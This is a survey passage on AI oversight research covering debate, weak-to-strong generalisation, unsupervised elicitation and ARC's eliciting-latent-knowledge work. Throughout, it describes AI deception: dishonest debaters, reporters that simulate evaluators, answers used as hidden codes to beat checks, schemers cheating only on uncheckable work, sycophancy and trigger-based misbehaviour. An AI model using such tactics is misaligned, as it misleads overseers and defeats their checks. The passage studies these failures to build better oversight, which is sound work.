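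Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two companies' models. At that correlation, both models miss the same 22% or so of faults. The correlation they measured between a person and a model was 0.41, which lowers the share to about 18%. They measured errors in answering questions, and errors in spotting faults may overlap more or less. Even so, adding a critic from another company might remove far less of the risk than the critic's own accuracy suggests, and a human judge might be worth keeping even if a model is more accurate, because people make different mistakes.

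Training makes the overlap between the errors the judge misses and those the critic misses more important. A model rewarded only when both accept its answer will learn to produce wrong answers that both miss. After enough training, these could make up most of its remaining errors, even if they were rare at first.

Model judges also share some biases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier research showing that they tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. Khan and colleagues had to limit the length of the arguments and run each model judgement twice, swapping the order of the debaters. Such precautions work only for biases that researchers already know about.

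In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, every judge came from the same developer as its critic. Three of the five pairs still gained from debate, so any faults that both models missed weren't enough to make the critic useless. Adding a second consultant, which gave another argument for an answer but no criticism, did not work as well as debate on the programming problems. The gain seems to have come from the criticism rather than from running the model again.

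### Debaters that improve as they compete

Supporters of debate respond to the problem of optimisation by arguing that training a single adviser to persuade makes it a better liar without helping the judge, whereas training two opponents also makes them better at exposing each other's lies. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, more persuasive debaters should make the judge more accurate.

Khan and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They created 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models by varying how many drafts each argument was chosen from and whether the model revised it after criticism. The debaters competed in a tournament scored only by the judge's approval, and nobody used the correct answers to pick arguments. Debaters did better when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same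 model then debated each other on new questions, the more persuasive debaters led the judge to the right answer more often. The same kind of optimisation made the judge less accurate when applied to consultants.

Other results also support this, though less strongly. In Michael and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%, but the sample was too small to be sure of either change. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate on a range of tasks, including some where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, but the gains were smaller than in earlier studies. Many of the errors in debates also seem fixable. In the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence 46% of the time, and a third of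 the time the judge had ended the debate before hearing a reply to the deciding point.

Choosing the best of 16 drafts is a weak substitute for training. It can only find arguments the model already writes at least occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can develop strategies that appear in none of the first 16 drafts. According to Kenton and colleagues, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported promising results in 2023 from training debaters by reinforcement learning on questions about the same kind of story. Those debates lasted only one turn, so neither debater could reply to the other's objections. They also had no human judges, so the experiment did not test whether people would have been harder or easier to fool.

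Training against a critic or checker has had some success outside debate. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a critic without their special training would need about 30 times as much computing power in its original training to catch as many planted bugs. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a weaker model could check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that this also made the solutions easier for people to check in limited time. However, the critic trained by McAleese and colleagues learned from bugs whose location somebody knew, while debaters on a question that nobody can answer would learn only from the judge's verdict.

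Michael and colleagues warn that their human debaters may have missed the best ways to cheat. Under stronger pressure, a dishonest debater might discover obfuscated arguments, or a weakness in the judge, that an honest opponent can't counter, and the judge's accuracy would then start to fall as debaters improved. Khan and colleagues' models had also had training that encouraged honesty, which may have made the truth easier for them to defend than it would be for a deceptive model. Researchers could test this by training debaters much harder on questions with known answers, keeping those answers out of the reward, and checking when, if ever, more persuasive debaters stop making the judge more accurate.

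## Does honesty on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

Some questions will remain uncheckable no matter how much help a judge gets. The simplest ELK method trains a model on questions that developers can check and relies on it to answer the rest honestly. ARC objected that the direct translator and the human simulator score equally well in training. Researchers have since formalized this objection as a theorem, and others have measured how well models do on questions harder than those their trainers could label.

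### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams extend Bayes nets, which ARC used for the SmartVault, with decision nodes for an agent's choices and utility nodes for the score it receives. The arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it decides.

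The main example is an AI system that reads a weather report and answers questions about the weather. The report gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but doesn't mention whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements, and from the measurements and the question to the system's answer. No arrow runs from sunshine to the score, because the developers have only the same report. They can mark an answer about the temperature, but they can't check one about sunshine against the facts.

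A variable that people can't observe today may become observable later. Astronomers used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where Neptune was, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow, as an extra camera in the SmartVault would.

The diagram also shows how an agent should respond when circumstances change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the score depends on the actual wind, a capable agent that learns of the fault will stop reporting the gauge's reading and instead estimate the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if it gives the best-scoring answers after any change of this kind.

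### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. A football referee who relies on his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, will occasionally repeat a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful. Another referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes. He is also honest, but the error comes from his own false belief rather than from the linesmen.

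Friedl and colleagues' first result gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. The agent's observations must determine the answer, which excludes the first referee, and the agent must be capable enough to have an accurate picture of its environment, which excludes the second. Above some threshold of capability, the agent's best guess is always right, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt and covers only agents whose answers affect nothing but their own score.

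This is encouraging because developers can't see an agent's beliefs and so can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers wherever they can check them. The condition on observations is strict, however. The weather reporter wouldn't meet it, because low rainfall and high temperatures make sunshine likely but not certain. Even when the condition isn't met, an agent scored against the facts does best by giving its best guess.

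Honesty in this sense can also leave out things an overseer needs to know. If an agent thinks there is a 51% chance that the diamond is in the vault, its honest answer is "yes". ARC's reporters gave probabilities, which would have revealed the doubt. Friedl and colleagues studied single answers instead, partly because language models usually make plain assertions.

Economists know ways to reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. But eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires a model that stays honest after training, when nobody rewards its answers.

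### What 10,000 labels can settle

Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 programs as sound or faulty, and developers train an agent to predict whether each program is sound. An honest agent gives its best guess about the program, while an agent that Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator gives its best guess about the engineer's verdict. An evaluation simulator is called a human simulator when the evaluator is a person.

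If all 10,000 labels are right, both agents can score 10,000. Suppose developers then use the trained agent on 1,000 programs written by a skilled attacker, who hid faults in 200 of them that the engineer would miss. If both agents recognise the faults, the honest one reports all 200 and the simulator reports none.

The impossibility theorem covers this situation. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training process does not favor one agent over another that does equally well, then training may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof formalizes ARC's argument that an agent whose goal is always to match the evaluator gets a perfect score throughout training.

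Wrong labels can break the tie in the simulator's favour, as ARC noted, but only if the agent can predict them. Suppose the engineer mislabels 500 training programs that contain a timing flaw the agent can recognise, and labels all the others correctly. The table shows how many labels each agent matches.

| Labels on the 500 programs with the flaw | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
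| All right | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 40% wrong | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| 60% wrong | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| All wrong | 9,500 | 10,000 |

If the engineer misses the flaw 40% of the time, "faulty" is still the best prediction of the label, so both agents give that answer. If the engineer misses it 60% of the time, the best prediction is "sound", and the simulator outperforms the other agent. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

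Whether a mistake is learnable depends on what the agent can tell about the evaluator. If the engineer misses the flaw in 40% of cases overall but nearly always in long files, the mistakes in long files are learnable. Better agents will find more such patterns. But the guarantee applies only to agents that earn the highest possible score. If the engineer misses the flaw in 60% of cases, copying the engineer gains 100 points in 10,000, and training might end before an agent learns to do this.

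### How much the theorem rules out

The impossibility result is less sweeping than the paper's title suggests. It shows that correct marks alone can't guarantee honesty, because training may produce the simulator. The theorem gives no probability, so it would still hold if training produced the simulator once in a million runs.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that training doesn't favour one capable agent over another, a condition the abstract leaves out. The theorem doesn't apply if training favours honest agents over equally successful simulators, and developers can try to bring this about with penalties that break the tie. The theorem also covers only feedback on an agent's answers, so it doesn't rule out methods that use the agent's internal computation.

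Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is. Friedl and colleagues assume the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch. If an agent's picture of the world contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond, it isn't clear what an honest answer about the diamond would be. They also assume the evaluator reasons from a correct picture of the world, which they acknowledge is too optimistic.

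Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often training produces an honest agent. Existing experiments have mostly measured whether answers are correct, which is easier than measuring whether they are honest.

### Strong students of weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of the human overseer. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, followed three steps:

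1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a much larger model on the small model's labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

They measured the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on weak labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of a copy of that model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that gives all the same answers as its teacher, including the mistakes, has a PGR of zero.

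The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but the size of the improvement depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from near zero with the weakest teachers to above 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. That task matters most for oversight because RLHF uses such predictions as the reward.

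Burns and colleagues could often improve on this. They added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. They also tried training two models of intermediate size in turn, each on labels from the one before. This helped on chess, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

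The students did copy some mistakes, and when the gap between teacher and student was large, they copied more as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions from theory: the teacher must be reasonably accurate, its confidence must roughly match its accuracy, and the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long.

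Burns and colleagues give two reasons why such tests may overstate how well the method works. First, the strong model has read a great deal of human text, which probably includes questions like those in the tests along with their answers, so the weak labels may only need to indicate which task to do. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to elicit. Second, the students had little practice at predicting the mistakes of small models, whereas a future model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people think. The human simulator may therefore be easier to learn than the weak-model simulator that these students mostly avoided.

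Experiments with image models began to address the problem of leaked answers. The student's initial training used pictures without labels, so it hadn't included the answers, yet the student did much better than the older image classifier that taught it. This reduces the concern that leakage explains the whole effect, but it doesn't address the imitation of people.

### From easy questions to hard ones

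An overseer can also limit labeling to questions that are easy enough to label correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained or prompted models with easy questions and tested them on hard ones. For example, they used high-school science questions to prepare models for college ones, and two- or three-step arithmetic problems to prepare them for problems with six to eleven steps. They compared these models with models given correctly labeled hard questions and models given no examples.

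Easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. They could work better than hard examples when hard questions were expensive to label or often mislabelled. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is. They also found signs that the benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty between easy and hard questions is large enough.

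The percentage measures improvement from training, so it can be high even when many of the model's answers are wrong. If a model is right 50% of the time without examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples give 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do, but the model is still wrong on 42% of the questions.

These tests also can't distinguish an honest model from one that simulates a knowledgeable evaluator. Experts know the answers to the hard questions, so a model that predicts what an expert would say scores the same as one that reports its own best guess. The two would differ on questions that experts can't answer, but the researchers would have no answer key for those.

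### Labels from the model itself

If evaluators' mistakes teach a model to simulate them, developers might do better without evaluators' labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples, using a method they call internal coherence maximisation. It searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

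P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled correct. α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

The search starts with a small number of randomly labelled examples, typically eight. At each step the model labels one more example, or relabels an old one, with the label it rates most likely given the others. The program repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, the program sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. Finally, the researchers train the model on the final labels.

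Suppose the model has to judge whether lying is more harmless than honesty, whether cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and whether the reverse of each is true. If it labels both honesty and correct code as more harmless, its labels follow one idea, so each helps predict the others. A set of labels that favors honesty but also cheating on tests fits no familiar idea and scores lower.

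The table compares models trained on such labels with models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Model's own labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
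| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from individual people) |

The blog posts are the most interesting case, because people were right only about 60% of the time, so a model that simulated them couldn't have reached 80%. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as a version trained with Anthropic's human labels, although it was worse at mathematics and coding.

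The method gives the model no information about which idea the developers have in mind. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only to pick the better poem, it matched that preference no better than chance. Truth is a more natural idea than a preference for the sun, but so is what educated people believe, and labels based on those beliefs could be just as coherent as labels based on truth. Wen and colleagues expect that people will still have to check whether the model has understood what they want, perhaps with the help of AI critics.

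*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods work. When labels are scarce, many ways of behaving fit them equally well, and choosing the one to which the original model assigns the highest overall probability guards against fitting accidental patterns in them. The guarantee depends on how well the original model reflects the process that produced the data. A model of human text should predict well what people write, but it may be unreliable on facts that people get wrong.

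### Three ways to break these methods

The usual test sets are tidier than the questions that arise in real oversight. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder ones. They tested both methods that use no labels and training on easy questions, which Sun and colleagues had also studied in 2024. They didn't test Wen and colleagues' full method, but they included one that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy.

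In one test, the researchers made something other than truth stand out by adding a remark to each mathematics problem saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. With extra punctuation, which stands out less to a model, most lost under five. Nearly all the methods sorted a set of political claims by political leaning, although the researchers had asked whether each claim was true.

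Another test simulated a monitor that sees almost only harmless activity. When 99% or more of the training examples were safe computer commands, every method that relied on those examples did poorly, ranking a safe command above a malicious one at most 75% of the time. Training on unrelated easy questions instead gave 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

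In the last test, some questions had no factual answer. The methods were about as confident in judging political opinions as in judging arithmetic, so an overseer couldn't have used their confidence to decide which answers to trust. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training helped in some cases but solved none of the three problems.

Canavan and colleagues studied fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and they left out weak-to-strong training. Newer models may do better. But their broader warning applies to any model: developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

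### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Burns and colleagues' students ignored some of their teachers' mistakes and copied others because training tends to find simple rules first. For a model that already understands a subject, telling the truth may be a simpler rule than reproducing the teacher's scattered misunderstandings. But "agree with the user" is also a simple rule, and an evaluator who likes agreement will reward it repeatedly.

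Under a proposal published in August, developers give the model a note with each training example describing who is marking it and how reliable that evaluator is. After training, they give the model a note describing an ideal evaluator, so that it uses its skill at simulating evaluators to simulate one who makes no mistakes.

In the first experiment, a small Llama model was trained only on politically slanted articles, each with a note giving its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When later given the note "unbiased", the model treated opposing political views even-handedly in 64.8% of tests, compared with 49.8% for models trained without notes and 49.4% for models trained with shuffled notes. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the notes prevented a little under half of the drop.

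The second experiment used sums with one-digit numbers. A user proposed an answer, and the model said whether it was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for objecting and *s* points for agreeing. The note stated how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Afterwards, the researchers described an evaluator with no suggestibility.

| | Wrongly agrees with the user | Accuracy |
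|---|---|---|
| No notes | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled notes | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct notes | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine training runs. In six, the model learned to follow the notes, and in the other three it kept flattering the user.

The step from training to use was also small. Whenever *s* was below 1, objecting to a wrong sum earned more than agreeing, so the model had practised honesty with stricter evaluators and only had to continue the trend. An overseer of superhuman work can't give a model that practice on the questions that matter. On those questions, the model has to work out what a perfect evaluator would say, and it might instead give the answer people imagine such an evaluator would give. Harris and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept and haven't compared their method with other methods.

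### Combining better labels with better generalisation

Assisted oversight tries to improve the labels, while weak-to-strong methods try to get good behaviour from poor labels. Ansh Radhakrishnan argued in 2023 that both address the same problem and that researchers should mix them freely. In one of his examples, a person compares two answers with the help of a model's critiques and says how confident they are. Developers then train the reward model only on the confident verdicts, or use all of them and reward the student model's own confidence, as Burns and colleagues did. In another example, developers train a stronger model by amplification, but add noise to the answers that the person and a weak model produce together, in the hope that the stronger model learns the task itself instead of the pair's habits.

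In the example with 10,000 programs, suppose a critic reduces the share of timing flaws that the engineer misses from 60% to 40%, and the agent can't predict which ones she will still miss. The agent can no longer learn the engineer's mistakes, so honest answers score as well as any others. The critic only has to be good enough that the engineer is usually right about every kind of program the agent can distinguish. But this only restores the tie between the honest agent and the simulator. Which one training produces still depends on how the model generalises.

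A weak overseer may also be able to help by criticising work without grading it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model learned from a weaker model's criticism of its attempts and improved on tests of reasoning and alignment. The method depends on the criticism not being misleading, which is easier to ensure on a test than on work that nobody can judge.

Radhakrishnan also questioned whether developers need to train on easy questions and hope that good behaviour carries over to hard ones. He suggested that some fields, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols, may be as hard as AI safety research but easier to check, perhaps because people have worked on them for longer. Developers could train a model on hard problems in such a field, with reliable labels, and hope that its good behaviour carries over to another field of similar difficulty. He thought this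 would probably be easier than getting good behaviour to carry over to much harder problems, but expected that developers would eventually need both.

His argument is weakest for a scheming model. Such a model could probably tell a cryptography problem from a safety problem, behave well on the cryptography problem, which people can check, and cheat on the safety problem. One commenter expected every weak-to-strong method to fail a test in which opponents prepare the strong model to defeat the method, but expected some forms of assisted oversight to pass. Radhakrishnan thought this test was too harsh for methods that use a model's internal states, because the opponents could shape those states in ways that a real schemer probably couldn't. He saw no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a schemer.

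## Can training be made to prefer the honest reporter?

The impossibility theorem applies only if training favours neither the direct translator nor an equally successful human simulator. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ARC tried to make training favour the direct translator by penalising features that a human simulator should have and a direct translator shouldn't.

### Adding a penalty

Training adjusts a reporter R to lower its loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are. With a penalty, the quantity to lower becomes

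L(R) = answer loss(R) + λ × penalty(R),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. ARC's sample code uses 0.1. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have an answer loss of zero, and the one with the lower penalty wins however small λ is. Labelling mistakes make this harder. If they cost the direct translator 10 points over 10,000 cases, its average answer loss is 0.001. With λ = 0.1, its penalty then has to be more than 0.01 lower than the human simulator's. A larger λ makes up for more mistakes, but it also makes training accept worse answers in exchange for a lower penalty.

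### Simplicity and speed

A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason. A direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, so a penalty on complexity might favour it. Developers could, for example, measure complexity by the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. They could also train a separate reporter for each kind of question, so that a reporter asked only about diamonds needs to translate very little.

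Penalising complexity should work if the predictor is small. But the direct translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, while the human simulator's depends only on people's picture of the world. Suppose the human simulator takes 10,000 units to describe. If a translator for a small predictor takes 2,000, the penalty favours the translator. If a translator for a much larger predictor takes 50,000, the penalty favours the human simulator.

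ARC worked this out for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the counts by objects that stay still, flicker or move diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, so its description doubles when the number of cells doubles. The rules people use to predict the objects grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating people is simpler than translating.

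Developers could penalise computing time instead. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to infer what a person would conclude from the whole video, while the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But if the predictor has 10 trillion nodes, the direct translator might have to read a huge number of them to find an answer, and simulating a person might be quicker.

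ARC found this counterexample less discouraging than the one for complexity. Developers would need training cases that slow the human simulator down but whose answers the predictor has already worked out, and ARC couldn't rule out that such cases exist. Recovering a message from its encrypted form is too hard for any simulator to do quickly, but that example doesn't help because it would probably defeat the direct translator too.

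### Where the reporter gets its information

The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation used to produce the values it reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, or it could read the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's computation.

Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after he has gone. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator cannot answer until the predictor reaches the rip, because the rip determines what people will believe.

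A more careful thief defeats this penalty. He first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point, it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it. A reporter will therefore finish earlier if it answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, than if it waits to establish whether the diamond is safe.

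Developers could also penalise a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would mean nothing in a different predictor. A human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way.

A human simulator can evade this by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsensical answers when attached to a different one. The description can be short even when the predictor is very large. For example, a physics simulation may track an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

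### Comparing answers across cases

A human simulator makes each answer convincing on its own, so its answers to different cases may be inconsistent with each other. In ARC's example, some plans have a harmless-looking feature X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the vault's computer memory. The predictor has learned that plans with X tamper with the camera 49% of the time and stop the thief 1% of the time. People see no significance in X and think each happens 1% of the time.

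With X, the video shows a diamond about half the time. The human simulator explains each of these videos as a person would, either by tampering or by a successful defence. People find the two explanations equally likely, so it reports each for about half of these videos. It almost never reports both, because either one explains the video on its own.

| In plans with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
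|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

Developers could penalise the human simulator because it reports both so much less often than independence would imply.

A reporter can learn to pass this check too. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for combinations of facts where they would show a suspicious correlation, and changes some answers to push the correlation the other way without contradicting the video. This requires information about errors in people's expectations, such as a diamond appearing after X more often than they would predict. Running the predictor many times to find these errors would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the people's own might reveal the same ones. If the predictor is a trillion times the size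 of the people's model, the reporter can run this intermediate model many times and still do much less computation than a direct translator.

ARC suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone could establish the truth. It said this argument was far from conclusive and thought that some check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

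### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already listed, but it didn't have to solve ELK. ARC then looked for new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

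The most common type of winning proposal was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI system. When two plans lead to the same video but only one keeps the diamond safe, only the direct translator gives different answers for the two plans, so its answers reveal more about the predictor's internal state. Developers could train the second system to guess that state from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the guesses are good.

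The reporter could cheat by hiding messages in its choice of words. If developers allow only "yes" and "no", it can still hide messages in its replies when people don't know the true answers. Suppose it is asked 100 unrelated questions of this kind, and the true answer to each is "no" 99% of the time. The true answers then carry only about 8 bits of information. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses its answers as a code can send 100 bits.

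Consistency checks would make this harder, because the answers would have to describe a world that could exist. But many possible worlds fit the same video, and the reporter could encode its message by choosing among them. Developers can avoid irrelevant questions, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, but they have to ask about tampering, which the video also leaves open. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always encode a message this way efficiently. It treated that ability as an additional pessimistic assumption, and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only under that assumption.

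Sam Marks proposed making the reporter continuous, which developers could do by penalising it if its answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. For example, in a series of thefts, thieves could raise a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long as the previous time in each later theft. In the tenth theft, raising the screen takes about two thousandths of a second, too short for the camera to catch. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, but the human simulator reports a theft in the ninth and a safe diamond in the tenth.

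It is difficult to measure how much the world has changed. The change in the predictor's activations, the obvious measure, may be unreliable. A predictor might describe the world in a list of sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly. Making the predictor's representation smoother may not be enough, because small differences can have large effects in the world itself. A slightly faster ball may clear an obstacle that a slower one hits, and end up somewhere quite different.

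Two winning entries would compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A third model, the compressor, would produce a short code that is enough to answer many questions but doesn't let another model reconstruct the video. Without the video, the reporter should find it harder to work out what a person would believe. But the compressor still has the full state, so it can simulate the person and pass on that person's answers in as few bits as possible. This code can be shorter than an honest one because it drops everything that means nothing to people.

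ARC doubted that this was always feasible, because the simplest version has to consider every possible world. It expected the best compressor in practice to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

Three more winning entries would train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, and penalise only the difference between each reporter and the next. Honest translation may be the simplest way to report on a weak predictor, and small updates might keep the reporter honest. ARC observed that many machine learning researchers are optimistic about AI honesty for a similar reason. But a predictor can develop an entirely new way of modelling the world alongside its old one. If translating the new part is much more complex than simulating people, the next reporter may stay honest about the old part but simulate people when reporting on the new part.

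### What a counterexample shows

A counterexample shows only that a penalty can fail. Most of ARC's counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating what the predictor knows, and whether that holds for a real network is an empirical question.

The penalties may also help even if they aren't sufficient. ARC thought they made a bad reporter's job harder, and its best guess at a practical method used many of them. Several penalties together may be harder to evade than any one alone, because evading one may incur another. For example, a trick that passes the consistency check takes extra computing time.

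The search for plans may find a kind of tampering that the reporter misses, even if such tampering would almost never occur by chance, so developers still couldn't treat the remaining failures as rare accidents.

### Explaining why a model behaves as it does

In 2021, ARC was most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers match this expectation because the predictor tracks the diamond, while the human simulator's answers match it because the simulator reasons from what people expect. To use this difference in training, developers would need a precise account of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour.

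ARC has since tried to develop one from heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a system, using plausible assumptions where a proof would need certainty. The most common assumption is that two things are independent unless there is a known reason they would be related. If someone points out such a reason, the estimate changes.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the model's structure suggests that the conditions are independent, the estimated chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who only ran the model would need about 10¹⁸ outputs to estimate this, but about three million are enough to estimate the chances of the three conditions separately.

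In mechanistic anomaly detection, developers would use an explanation of this kind to account for the model's behavior in ordinary cases, then flag any output that didn't arise for the same reason. In the SmartVault, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because the predictor represents a diamond on the pedestal. If a plan covers the lens with a photograph, the video still shows a diamond, but that representation no longer accounts for it, so the detector raises an alarm. Developers would learn that the video had an unusual cause without having to translate the predictor's concepts into their own.

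But an unusual reason can be harmless. Replacing the camera with a newer model might change how the picture is produced, so developers would have to decide which differences matter. They would also have to keep undetected thefts out of the ordinary cases, because otherwise tampering would be one of the usual reasons.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher's own view, reports that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly paused work on it while studying why models do well in ordinary cases.

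### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, called the matching sampling principle. One can estimate a network's average output by running it on 1/ε² random inputs (10,000 for ε = 0.01) and taking the mean. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of the outputs. According to the principle, for every kind of network, some "mechanistic" method can do at least as well in about the same time if it is also given a suitable explanation of the network. The method has to do well on average over many different questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

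ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what one has seen. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. If someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method revises the estimate only for those 100 inputs, which gives an average of about 0.0001, unless an explanation shows that the other inputs behave the same way. This caution matters for a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, an example from *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton.

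ARC hopes to build each explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training itself. This would roughly double the computation required. The 2021 report wanted a solution that added only a little, but ARC now considers doubling a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Waiting until training is over might not work, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a finished network could hide an algorithm this way, inspecting it would be hopeless in the worst case.

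In spring 2025 David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts about finding explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection and estimating low probabilities. Much of ARC's current programme is newer than these posts, but difficulties remain in all three areas.

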